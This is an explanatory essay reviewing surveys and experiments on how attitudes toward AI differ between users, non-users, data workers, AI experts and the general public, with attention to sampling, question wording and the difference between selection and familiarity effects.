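# How attitudes toward AI differ with proximity to the technology: users, developers, skeptics and the general public

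## Kinds of closeness to AI and how surveys measure attitudes

Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are people's feelings, expectations and judgments about AI systems, the companies that make them and the rules that should govern them. These attitudes differ by age, sex, political party and income, and also by proximity, meaning how directly a person deals with AI. An engineer who trains a chatbot is close to the technology. An office worker who uses the chatbot to write letters and a family who lives next to a data center, a large building full of computers that run AI, are close to it in other ways.

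Americans in general are wary of AI. When Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, asked adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. It is hard to test whether this wariness comes from distance and fades as people get closer to AI, because closeness and a favorable attitude can each mean several things, and a difference between two groups is weak evidence about what caused it.

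### Building, using, understanding and living nearby

A person can be close to AI by building it, using it, understanding it or living near it. Builders research, develop or sell AI systems for a living. Understanding AI means knowing how the systems work, and researchers call this knowledge AI literacy when they test it rather than ask people how well informed they feel. An engineer at an AI company probably builds, uses and understands AI, but most people are close to it in some of these ways and not others.

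People who use AI regularly do not necessarily understand how it works. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalyzed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Only 27% of regular AI users knew that a chatbot writes a reply by guessing which words should come next, while 44% thought it looks the answer up in a database. The figures for the public as a whole were about the same (28% and 45%). Frequent users did better on a question about how AI learns to write, but non-users were slightly more likely than users to know that chatbots make things up.

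Feeling informed about AI is different from being informed. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults described themselves as somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, far more than the 28% who could identify what a chatbot does.

Some people help build AI without using it. Data labelers sort, check and annotate the examples AI systems learn from. One in Cairo might tag street photographs from home for a few cents each and never have opened a chatbot. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), data labelers do most of the labor that AI requires, and well-paid engineers are a small fraction of the workforce. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, describes data workers as "closest to the production of AI." People don't necessarily take these jobs because they are enthusiastic about AI. The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, published an account by a former annotator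 who was "horrified and fascinated" by generative AI and applied out of a "know-your-enemy impulse."

Some people may encounter AI mainly through the noise of a nearby data center and their electricity bills. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community. Among those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

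Pollsters have trouble measuring even use, which looks like the easiest of the four. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out search tools and smart home devices. The answer "daily" was also too broad, since people who used AI once a day felt quite differently about it from people who used it many times a day. The boundary between users and non-users is also unclear. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots but about 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. So at least a tenth of adults read these summaries but would count as non-users in a question about chatbots.

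### Six attitudes that polls measure

Polls mostly measure six things: general feeling about AI, expected personal benefit, expected effect on society, trust in the accuracy of AI's answers, trust in the companies, and support for regulation. Pew's question about concern and excitement is the best-known measure of general feeling.

People tend to be more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively; for their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% bad for them personally. The word "society" may itself account for part of this gap. In an October 2025 survey (University of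 Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American.

Trust in AI's accuracy is low even where use is high. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Therefore, at least 30% of adults had used AI for research without trusting it most of the time.

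Measured trust in companies depends on which companies the pollster means. About six in ten of Pew's respondents were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% trusted them at least somewhat to use it responsibly. Support for regulation is also different from trust in the people who would write the rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it well. In October 2026, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) found that 49% trusted neither party to handle AI.

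One person can therefore score high on one attitude and low on another, which a single scale from "against" to "for" would not show. A South African interviewed by Gallup was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and feared that "this thing is gonna kill us." Quinnipiac found a similar mix in a larger group, people who said they knew a great deal about AI. They were more often excited than people who said they knew hardly anything (44% versus 12%), but also more often *very concerned* (50% versus 31%).

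Whether users view AI more favorably than non-users depends on what a survey asks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, compared heavy users with people who had not used AI in the past month. Of the heavy users, 29% expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of the non-users. The gap was smaller on regulation, where 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little. The two groups differed little on new data centers in their own area (60% and 64% opposed them) and on privacy (69% and 68% expected harm).

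### Who answers

In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac draws its sample by calling randomly generated telephone numbers. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos keep standing online panels, whose members they or their contractors recruit at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Random selection lets pollsters calculate a margin of error, such as the plus or minus 2 percentage points that ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos give for their sample of 2,545 adults. The margin covers only the error from choosing respondents by chance, and the same pollsters warn that "sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls."

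Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, often in return for small payments. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for careless or insincere answers, or for differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites as an example an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

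A convenience sample consists of whoever the researcher can reach. For example, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* is a voluntary web questionnaire from an advocacy group and a union for people who do the labor behind AI systems. It can reveal experiences that a national poll would miss, but not how common they are among all data workers, since workers with a grievance may be the most likely to fill it in.

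Surveys of AI experts are not probability samples of all AI experts, because no register of them exists. Pollsters have to make a list, usually from the authors and speakers at AI conferences, as Pew did for its expert survey, or from job titles. A conference list leaves out engineers at firms that publish nothing, as well as data labelers in Cairo. A random sample from a list represents only the people on it, and not all of them reply. There are also no census figures for AI experts against which to weight the replies. The rule for deciding who counts as an expert therefore matters a good deal.

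### How the question changes the answer

Writing for Our World in Data in November 2026, Roser compared five recent US surveys that all used probability samples. The pollsters asked about AI in different ways, and three offered a middle answer.

| Survey (2026) | What people judged | Favorable | Middle answer | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More AI in daily life: excited or concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% |
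| Gallup, May | More good or more harm | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More good or more harm in day-to-day life | 34% | not offered | 55% |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | not offered | 57% |

Unfavorable answers outnumber favorable ones in every row, which is Roser's main point. The ratio is more than five to one in Pew's survey but less than one and a half to one in the ABC News poll. Most of the variation in this ratio comes from the favorable column, which ranges from 9% to 42%, while the unfavorable column ranges only from 39% to 57%. My best reading is that many people who choose a middle answer when it is offered lean favorable when it isn't, but the five surveys also differ in subject, month and method, so the table alone cannot confirm this.

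In another part of its poll, Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately instead of making respondents choose. It found that 35% were at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. In Gallup's test interviews, participants objected to choosing between "hopeful" and "worried" (one in India was "70% hopeful and 30% worried"), so the final questionnaire has a separate yes-or-no question for each emotion.

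A survey's vocabulary can also affect its results. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that Pew keeps technical terms out of its questions for the public. She thinks even "AI recognises patterns in data" is too technical, because a retired aunt, for example, might reasonably wonder what data are. But a question broad enough for everyone may seem vague to an engineer. When experts in one pollster's survey seem more optimistic than the public in another's, some of the gap may come from wording alone.

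### What a difference between groups can prove

Most of the figures so far come from one-time surveys. A panel study asks the same people the same questions at several times. Pollsters also call a standing pool of respondents a "panel." Pew's yearly trend on concern and excitement draws on such a pool, but it compares totals without following individuals. Annenberg's survey is a panel study in the strict sense, because 1,241 people answered both in February–March and in June–July 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples and by 12.5 points among the people who answered twice, so the rise came from people changing their answers, not from differences in who took part.

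*Appendix C* of a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, describes a small randomized experiment. Each respondent saw the term "AI," "automation," "machine learning" or "robotics" at random, and the researchers tested whether the term affected which applications people associated with it. Because the terms were assigned randomly, any difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the term. Researchers could similarly assign people at random to use a chatbot and test whether using it changes their attitudes toward AI.

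An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a one-time survey of 100 people finds 40 users of AI, of whom 20 are favorable, and 60 non-users, of whom 12 are favorable. Half of the users like AI and only a fifth of the non-users do. Two quite different histories lead to that result:

| | Favorable before, among the 40 later users | Favorable before, among the 60 others | Favorable now, among the 40 users | Favorable now, among the 60 others |
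|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use creates liking | 8 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Liking leads to use | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |

In the top row, a fifth of the people in each group start out favorable to AI. Forty people get AI at work, regardless of their attitude, and 12 of them come to like it. This is a familiarity effect, a change in attitude caused by contact, though contact can also make people like a thing less. In the bottom row, nobody changes their mind. Of the 32 people who liked AI from the start, 20 took it up, as did 20 of the 68 who didn't like it. This is a selection effect, where the groups differ because people with a certain attitude chose to join one of them.

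The survey captures only the two right-hand columns, which are identical. But the histories lead to very different results if the 60 non-users are given AI. If use creates liking at the same rate as before, 18 of the 48 unfavorable non-users will become favorable, raising the total number of favorable people from 32 to 50. If liking leads to use, the total will stay at 32.

A panel study helps because it recovers the left-hand columns. It still leaves room for a third cause, such as a new job that brings both a chatbot and cheerful colleagues. Only a lottery for access removes that possibility. Mixed cases are likely as well, and there may be one in the Annenberg data. Between the two waves the share of non-users expecting a negative national impact rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. It looks as if the camps were drifting apart. But Annenberg sorted people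 afresh each time, and the share who had not used AI in the past month grew from 16% to 21%. If disappointed users stopped using AI, they took their opinions with them into the other group, and the gap could widen without anybody changing their mind. (The groups are also small enough that some of the movement may be noise.)

Panel studies are prone to regression to the mean. A person's answer on a given day depends partly on a settled view and partly on chance, such as a bad headline that morning or a hasty click. When people give the most extreme answers, chance has usually made those answers more extreme than their settled views. The next time they are surveyed, their answers will be milder on average, even if nothing has happened to change their views.

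The correlation between two rounds of answers indicates how strong this pull is. It would be 1 if everyone kept exactly their place relative to the others, and 0 if the first answer were no guide to the second. For AI's expected impact on the country, Annenberg Public Policy Center reports 0.64. If the average and the spread of answers stay the same, people who start a certain distance from the average will, roughly speaking, be 0.64 of that distance from it four months later. About a third of their extremity disappears. (Some of them will really have changed their minds, since the correlation can't tell accident from conversion.)

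So a researcher who selects the people most hostile to AI, gives them a chatbot for four months and surveys them again should expect their attitudes to have softened, even if the chatbot had no effect. The study needs a randomly assigned comparison group that is equally hostile at the start but gets no chatbot. Only the difference between the two groups' changes can be attributed to chatbot use.

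## How far AI experts and the public disagree

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, but they share many of the public's worries. The best-known evidence is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for which Pew asked both groups many of the same questions. It surveyed 5,410 US adults from its randomly recruited panel in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, then kept those who lived in the US and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, so the group probably includes people who study AI without building it. Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts in depth that autumn.

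### Large gaps on benefits, small gaps on many harms

The table gives the share of each group with a favorable expectation. All rows except the first are about AI's effect over the next 20 years and come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*.

| Favorable expectation (2024) | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% | 52 |
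| Good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Good for the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Good for medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| Good for the United States | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Good for school education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Good for arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
| Good for the news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Good for elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

A third of the public did not know whether AI would help or harm them, but this uncertainty explains little of the gap. Among people who gave an opinion, about 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit, a gap of 48 points compared with 52 among all respondents.

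Experts were also less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall (39% versus 64%). But they were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% versus 33%) and lawyers (38% versus 23%). One expert said of truck drivers that "they'll be gone in 10, 20 years probably." The public was more pessimistic about teachers, and 73% of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

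AI experts and the public gave similar answers on several harms. Among experts, 61% thought AI would harm elections, compared with 50% of the public. Large majorities were highly concerned about people getting false information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public), and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Nearly six in ten people in each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. But the public was much more worried than experts about job loss (56% versus 25%) and about people losing touch with one another (57% versus 37%).

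These expert figures are more than two years old. The public's general feeling about AI has barely changed since. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share more concerned than excited went from 51% in August 2024 to 52% in June 2026, and the share more excited than concerned went from 11% to 9%. Experts' views may have changed more, in either direction. The 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, still uses Pew's 2024 figures for its main comparison of experts with the public.

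### Splits among the experts

Men and women disagree about AI among both experts and the general public, but the gap is wider among experts. Pew Research Center found that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Among experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI, and 58% of men and 30% of women said they would one day trust it with important decisions. Female experts were still more positive than men in the public, but by a much smaller margin than male experts.

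It is unclear why the split between men and women is wider among experts. Women in AI may have seen more of the field's problems with bias, or they may work more often in areas such as ethics, where finding problems is part of the job.

University and industry experts disagree mostly about how far to trust companies. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked for companies. Industry experts have a financial stake in the question as well as a closer view of the companies. The two groups differed less about AI's effect on the country, with 55% of university experts and 63% of industry experts positive. They had similar confidence in the government.

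In Pew's survey, 55% of experts and 59% of the public lacked confidence in companies, but this agreement depends on how many industry and university experts answered. The gap between experts and the public would have been 20 points with only industry experts and zero with only university experts.

### Researchers see more benefit without dismissing the risks

A larger survey shows a similar pattern. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world in June and July 2024. They compared some of the answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups most often picked the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without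 consent, and cybercrime.

The comparison is loose because one group was worldwide and the other national, and the surveys were a year apart. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between the answers of UK-based researchers and those of the rest.

In a survey, Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. This is evidence against the idea that experts are optimistic because they don't see the dangers.

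A German study can be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from perceived benefits and how much from perceived risks. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who worked on AI to rate 15 short scenarios each, drawn at random from a list of 71. The scenarios ranged from AI that drives cars to AI that destroys humanity. Participants rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

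| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts' average for overall value was slightly below zero, so they were not enthusiastic, though they were less negative than the public. The list included many grim scenarios, which would lower anyone's average.

Brauner and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts overall value from perceived benefit, perceived risk and group. Each extra point of benefit adds about 0.70 points of value, and each extra point of risk subtracts about 0.35. Experts rated benefit 20.5 points higher than the public did, which adds about 14 points to their predicted value, and rated risk 15.4 points lower, which adds about 5. Together, these differences predict a slightly larger gap than the actual 15.7 points. The equation therefore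 predicts that a member of the public would rate value about 4 points higher than an expert who perceived the same risks and benefits.

By this estimate, perceived benefits account for nearly three quarters of the explained difference. The figure should be treated with some caution, because asking whether AI is "useful" is close to asking whether it is "positive", and the answers were highly correlated. Still, it fits the other surveys' findings.

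The experts rated some scenarios more negatively than the public did. They gave AI that divides society an average value of −78, compared with the public's −40, and AI that supervises private life −67, compared with −51. They were far more positive about self-driving cars (50 versus 4). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so these figures are rough. Across all scenarios, the two groups mostly agreed on which were better and which were worse, with a correlation of 0.86 between their average value ratings.

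*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April, and Petrova (2026) brought it to a wider audience in July with *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. "Radically different" is too strong, because the researchers call most of their effects small. The data are also about three years older than the paper. Petrova notes that the participants were mainly Germans surveyed in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

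### A survey in which half the practitioners were negative

Not every group of experts is optimistic. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed AI practitioners (academics and industry professionals) and members of the public in 2025. Among practitioners, 46% were negative about AI's present effect on society and 51% about its future effect. The public was more negative, at 83% and 77%. Among the public, 56% saw no net benefit from AI in any of the areas listed, which included healthcare and research, compared with 21% of practitioners.

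Loakman and Lin used a small convenience sample, recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website where people fill in each other's surveys. They removed practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5, and their final sample had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly European. Among 76 practitioners, the difference between 46% and 51% is about four people, which is too few to conclude that practitioners expect things to get worse.

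In Pew's survey, 15% of experts and 35% of the general public expected AI to be bad for the country over 20 years. Loakman and Lin's practitioners were more negative than either group. The two groups of experts therefore differ from each other by more than Pew's experts differ from Pew's public.

Both experts and the public were much more negative in Loakman and Lin's survey than in Pew's, so the most likely causes are ones that affected both groups, such as the question or the recruitment. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as answers, while Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale. People who answer a survey about AI on Reddit may also have unusually strong opinions. The surveys differ in country and year as well. The gap between experts and the public was more similar across the two surveys than the level of optimism was. The share who were negative about AI's future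 effect was 26 points higher among the public than among experts in Loakman and Lin's survey, and 20 points higher in Pew's.

Loakman and Lin suggest that some practitioners who think AI is bad for society may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. That is plausible, but they may also stay for the salary or because they like the work.

Loakman and Lin's two groups also disagreed about copyright. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be able to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, compared with 4% of the public. Most practitioners (64%) were against it, as were 90% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues asked a similar question and found a much smaller gap. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of their industry researchers and 20% of the UK public thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, while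 academics were even more likely than the public to insist on permission. The practitioners' figures are similar in the two surveys, but the public's are very different (4% and 20%). This could be because Loakman and Lin's question mentioned consent, or because their public sample was unusually hostile to the practice. Either way, their 27-point gap probably overstates the disagreement in the wider population.

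Among the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Part of this gap may come from different definitions of creativity. A chatbot could qualify as creative if that means producing new combinations of ideas, but probably not if it requires intention or lived experience. The two groups differed less on consciousness, with about half of all respondents strongly rejecting the claims that AI is or will become capable of thought and consciousness.

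### Similar forecasts can go with different policies

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning that they perceive and feel things from their own point of view. The median researcher put the chance that such a system already existed at 1%, and the median member of the public at 5%. For 2034 the medians were 25% and 30%, and for 2100 they were 70% and 60%. When Dreksler and colleagues combined all the forecasts, they found no significant difference in when the two groups expected AI with subjective experience to arrive, but the public gave a higher chance that it would never arrive (a median of 25%, against 10% for researchers).

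The public and researchers differed much more on what to do about AI with subjective experience. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Support for immediate government regulation was 66% among the public and 41% among researchers.

This complicates Pew's finding that experts and the public agree about regulation. Pew asked whether the government was more likely to do too little or too much, not how much regulation people wanted. Someone who wants a ban and someone who wants a reporting requirement can both expect the government to do too little. Dreksler and colleagues asked about specific measures and found weaker agreement. Their topic is unusual, though, so the same may not hold for regulating ordinary chatbots.

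The public and experts are further apart on other forecasts. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, compares their forecasts for the share of US work hours that people will work with help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert forecast is 18%, and the public's is 10%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts the share at about 4% in November 2024.

The chapter misstates the experts' forecasts in two places. Its list of highlights gives 80% instead of 18%, and its text gives 18% for both 2027 and 2030. The forecast for 2027 was 8%, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a forecasting question that quotes the original results.

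The forecasts come from a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe as 339 carefully chosen experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel is still running, and its eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, again collected forecasts from experts and the public. This wave is the most up-to-date source on what experts expect, but people can expect more AI without welcoming it. Someone who thinks AI will take over a fifth of office work by 2030 may be delighted or horrified. The public also forecast higher electricity use by AI than the experts did, which does not suggest enthusiasm.

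### How much of the gap comes from who was asked

With no register of AI experts to draw on, each survey made its own rule for who counted as one.

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Number | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brauner and colleagues | Academics with at least basic knowledge of AI and over a year's experience, mostly in Germany | 119 | Early 2023 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Authors at five leading AI conferences or in one journal | 582 | May 2024 |
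| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers in an online repository | 4,260 | June–July 2024 |
| Pew Research Center | US authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | August–October 2024 |
| Loakman and Lin | People who said they worked in AI and knew it reasonably well | 76 | 2025 |

Some of these definitions of an expert are loose. Of Brauner and colleagues' 119 experts, 62 described themselves as only well informed or as having basic knowledge. The definitions also favor university researchers, because academics publish more. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. None of the surveys gives separate results for engineers at the companies that make the most advanced systems, who are the people closest to the technology. The differences Pew found between experts in universities and in industry suggest that these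 engineers would be somewhat more positive about AI and much more trusting of companies, but this is a guess.

Few of the invited experts replied. Dreksler and colleagues' final sample was 6.2% of the researchers who received their email, and O'Donovan and colleagues' was about 4% of the 99,516 authors they invited. The surveys overstate experts' optimism if enthusiasts were more likely to answer, and understate it if worried people were. As precautions, Dreksler and colleagues did not reveal the specific topic in their invitation and paid the equivalent of $50, while O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing.

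The public samples also vary. Pew recruited at random, while Dreksler and colleagues used Prolific, an opt-in panel, and matched their sample to the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The public side of the forecasting panel was about 1,400 people whom Wladawsky-Berger calls "especially engaged." Their forecasts may well be closer to the experts' than the average person's would be, in which case the real gap would be wider.

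Differences between men and women explain a small part of the gap. Men are usually more positive about AI, and expert samples are mostly male (81% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and 78% in Brauner and colleagues'). In Pew's figures on whether AI will be good for the country, the gap between experts and the public is 41 points among men and 24 points among women. With equal numbers of men and women in both groups, the overall gap would be about 33 points instead of 39, so the excess of men accounts for roughly a sixth of it.

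Differences in education and income are harder to adjust for. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 93% of researchers had a graduate degree. Experts also tend to earn more than most people, and someone with a secure and well-paid job has less to fear from automation. But for education and income to explain the remaining 33 points in Pew's survey, Americans with degrees and salaries similar to the experts' would have to be about three times as likely as the average American to expect good things from AI.

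Loakman and Lin's public sample provides a little evidence against this. About 60 of its members (30%) worked in technology but not in AI. They presumably resemble AI practitioners in education and income more than most of the public does, yet their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. With so few people, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

Concern that AI regulation will be too weak may rise with education. A 2025 survey in all 50 states, which Stanford HAI reports, found that 46% of college graduates thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 34% of people with a high school education or less. People with household incomes above $100,000 were also more likely to think so than people with incomes below $30,000 (44% versus 35%). If this pattern holds for Pew's respondents, experts might be less worried about weak regulation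 than people with similar education.

The studies made few adjustments of this kind. Pew weighted its public sample but not its expert answers. Brauner and colleagues repeated their analysis with a random subset of the public as small as the expert group and got similar results. This addresses the unequal sample sizes, but the subset was still older and had more women than the expert group (in the full samples, the median age was 51 for the public and 36.5 for the experts). Dreksler and colleagues ran exploratory regressions on age, gender, AI use, politics and religiosity, but their main comparisons use unadjusted averages. None of the main comparisons holds education and income constant. A better test would ask the same questions of AI experts and people with similar degrees and salaries in other fields, such as doctors or civil engineers.

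## Whether using AI changes what people think of it

People who use AI view it more favorably than people who don't. In 2025 Google paid the polling company Ipsos to interview 21,000 people in 21 countries. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that 86% of people who used AI a lot were more excited about its possibilities than concerned about its risks, compared with 69% of users overall and 29% of non-users. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in how people read the result. In its summary, Google attributes the gap to experience ("Familiarity with AI continues to create optimism"), but the figures could be the same if people who already liked AI were more likely to use it.

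Some of the gap could also come from differences in age, sex or education. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, examined this in a side analysis of Pew's August 2024 survey of the US public. They modeled how people expected AI to affect the country over 20 years, from very positive to very negative, and held constant age, gender, race, education, income, place of residence and political ideology. The coefficient for using generative AI was −0.539, where negative numbers mean more optimism, so users' odds of giving a more favorable answer were about 1.7 times those of non-users with the same background. If 15% of those non-users expected AI to be good for the country, the model would predict about 23% among the users.

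A gap remains after these adjustments and is slightly larger than the gap between men and women in the same model. Rafe and Das did not weight the answers to match the population, and they stress that the result cannot separate an effect of use from a selection effect. Even among people of the same age and income, optimists may be more likely to try AI.

Selection is an especially plausible explanation in some groups. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 computing students in the Netherlands and found that college and university students who used AI more were less worried about its effect on their learning. Students who fear that AI will stop them learning have a reason to avoid it.

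In a study by Horowitz and colleagues, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery, but not of autonomous weapons (cited in Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*).

### Why use might change attitudes

There is decent reason to expect that using AI in itself affects what people think of it. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some of them once or twice and others up to 25 times. People tended to prefer whatever they had seen most often, even though seeing it had brought them no benefit. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. If it applies to chatbots, people should warm to them through repeated contact alone. But mere exposure probably explains only a small part of how use changes attitudes,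 because a chatbot can also save someone an afternoon of work or give them a false answer.

Users also learn what a tool does well and badly, which can make them more favorable toward AI, less favorable, or both at once. An office worker may come to rely on AI for summarizing meetings but give up on it for spreadsheets.

According to expectation-confirmation theory, whether using AI raises or lowers a person's opinion of it depends on what they expected. In the version that information-systems researcher Anol Bhattacherjee published in 2001, people compare a system's performance with what they expected before using it. Their satisfaction depends on the difference, and it affects whether they keep using the system. Suppose an AI assistant saves two employees two hours a week each. The employee who expected to save five hours will probably be disappointed, and the one who expected to save none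 will be pleasantly surprised.

If only mere exposure mattered, both employees would come to like the assistant more. Expectation-confirmation theory instead predicts that their opinions will move toward each other. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, so without a comparison group, researchers will find it hard to tell disappointment from chance.

### Experiments on liking, usefulness and trust

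*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomized trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, at a large software company. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The researchers randomly assigned engineers who had never used Copilot either to use it or to avoid AI coding tools for three weeks, and asked about their beliefs before and after. They balanced the two groups so that both started with similar levels of liking and trust. A third group of engineers who already used Copilot carried on as before.

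Among the engineers who got Copilot, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust in the tools did not change significantly. Agreement that they generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, just short of statistical significance. Some engineers enjoyed Copilot even when it was wrong. One wrote that some suggestions "led me down the wrong path" but that Copilot was good at prompting a different way of thinking.

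The company's engineers had shown the same pattern before the trial began. Of those with Copilot experience, 86% thought AI coding tools were useful, compared with 44% of those without, and 72% liked using them, compared with 43%. But only about a fifth of each group trusted the code. The trial therefore moved the two attitudes on which experienced and inexperienced engineers differed, and left alone the one on which they agreed. This is what one would expect if much of the gap at this company was a familiarity effect. (In later industry surveys, developers' trust in AI tools has fallen even as more of them use the tools.)

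Although *Dear Diary* was randomized, its evidence is weaker than that implies, because Butler and colleagues compared each group's answers before and after and did not directly test whether the Copilot group changed more than the control group. For example, agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose significantly in the Copilot group, from 4.22 to 4.46, but it also rose from 4.23 to 4.46 in the control group. The increase is therefore not good evidence that using AI made people more confident.

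About a quarter of the engineers assigned to Copilot never used generative AI, and about a quarter of the control group did. The researchers excluded these people, and anyone who didn't finish the surveys, from the analysis of changed beliefs, leaving 35 engineers in the Copilot group and 29 in the control group. Engineers who never opened Copilot may well have expected the least from it, so dropping them reintroduces some selection bias. Still, the increase in liking was large, and liking did not change significantly in the control group.

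Later experiments with chatbots also found that people come to like the tool they use. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many of them had little or no experience with chatbots. Those who had a short conversation with a chatbot feared it less and enjoyed it more than those who did not. They also became more critical and realistic about what it could do, so, as with Copilot, liking the tool more did not make people more credulous.

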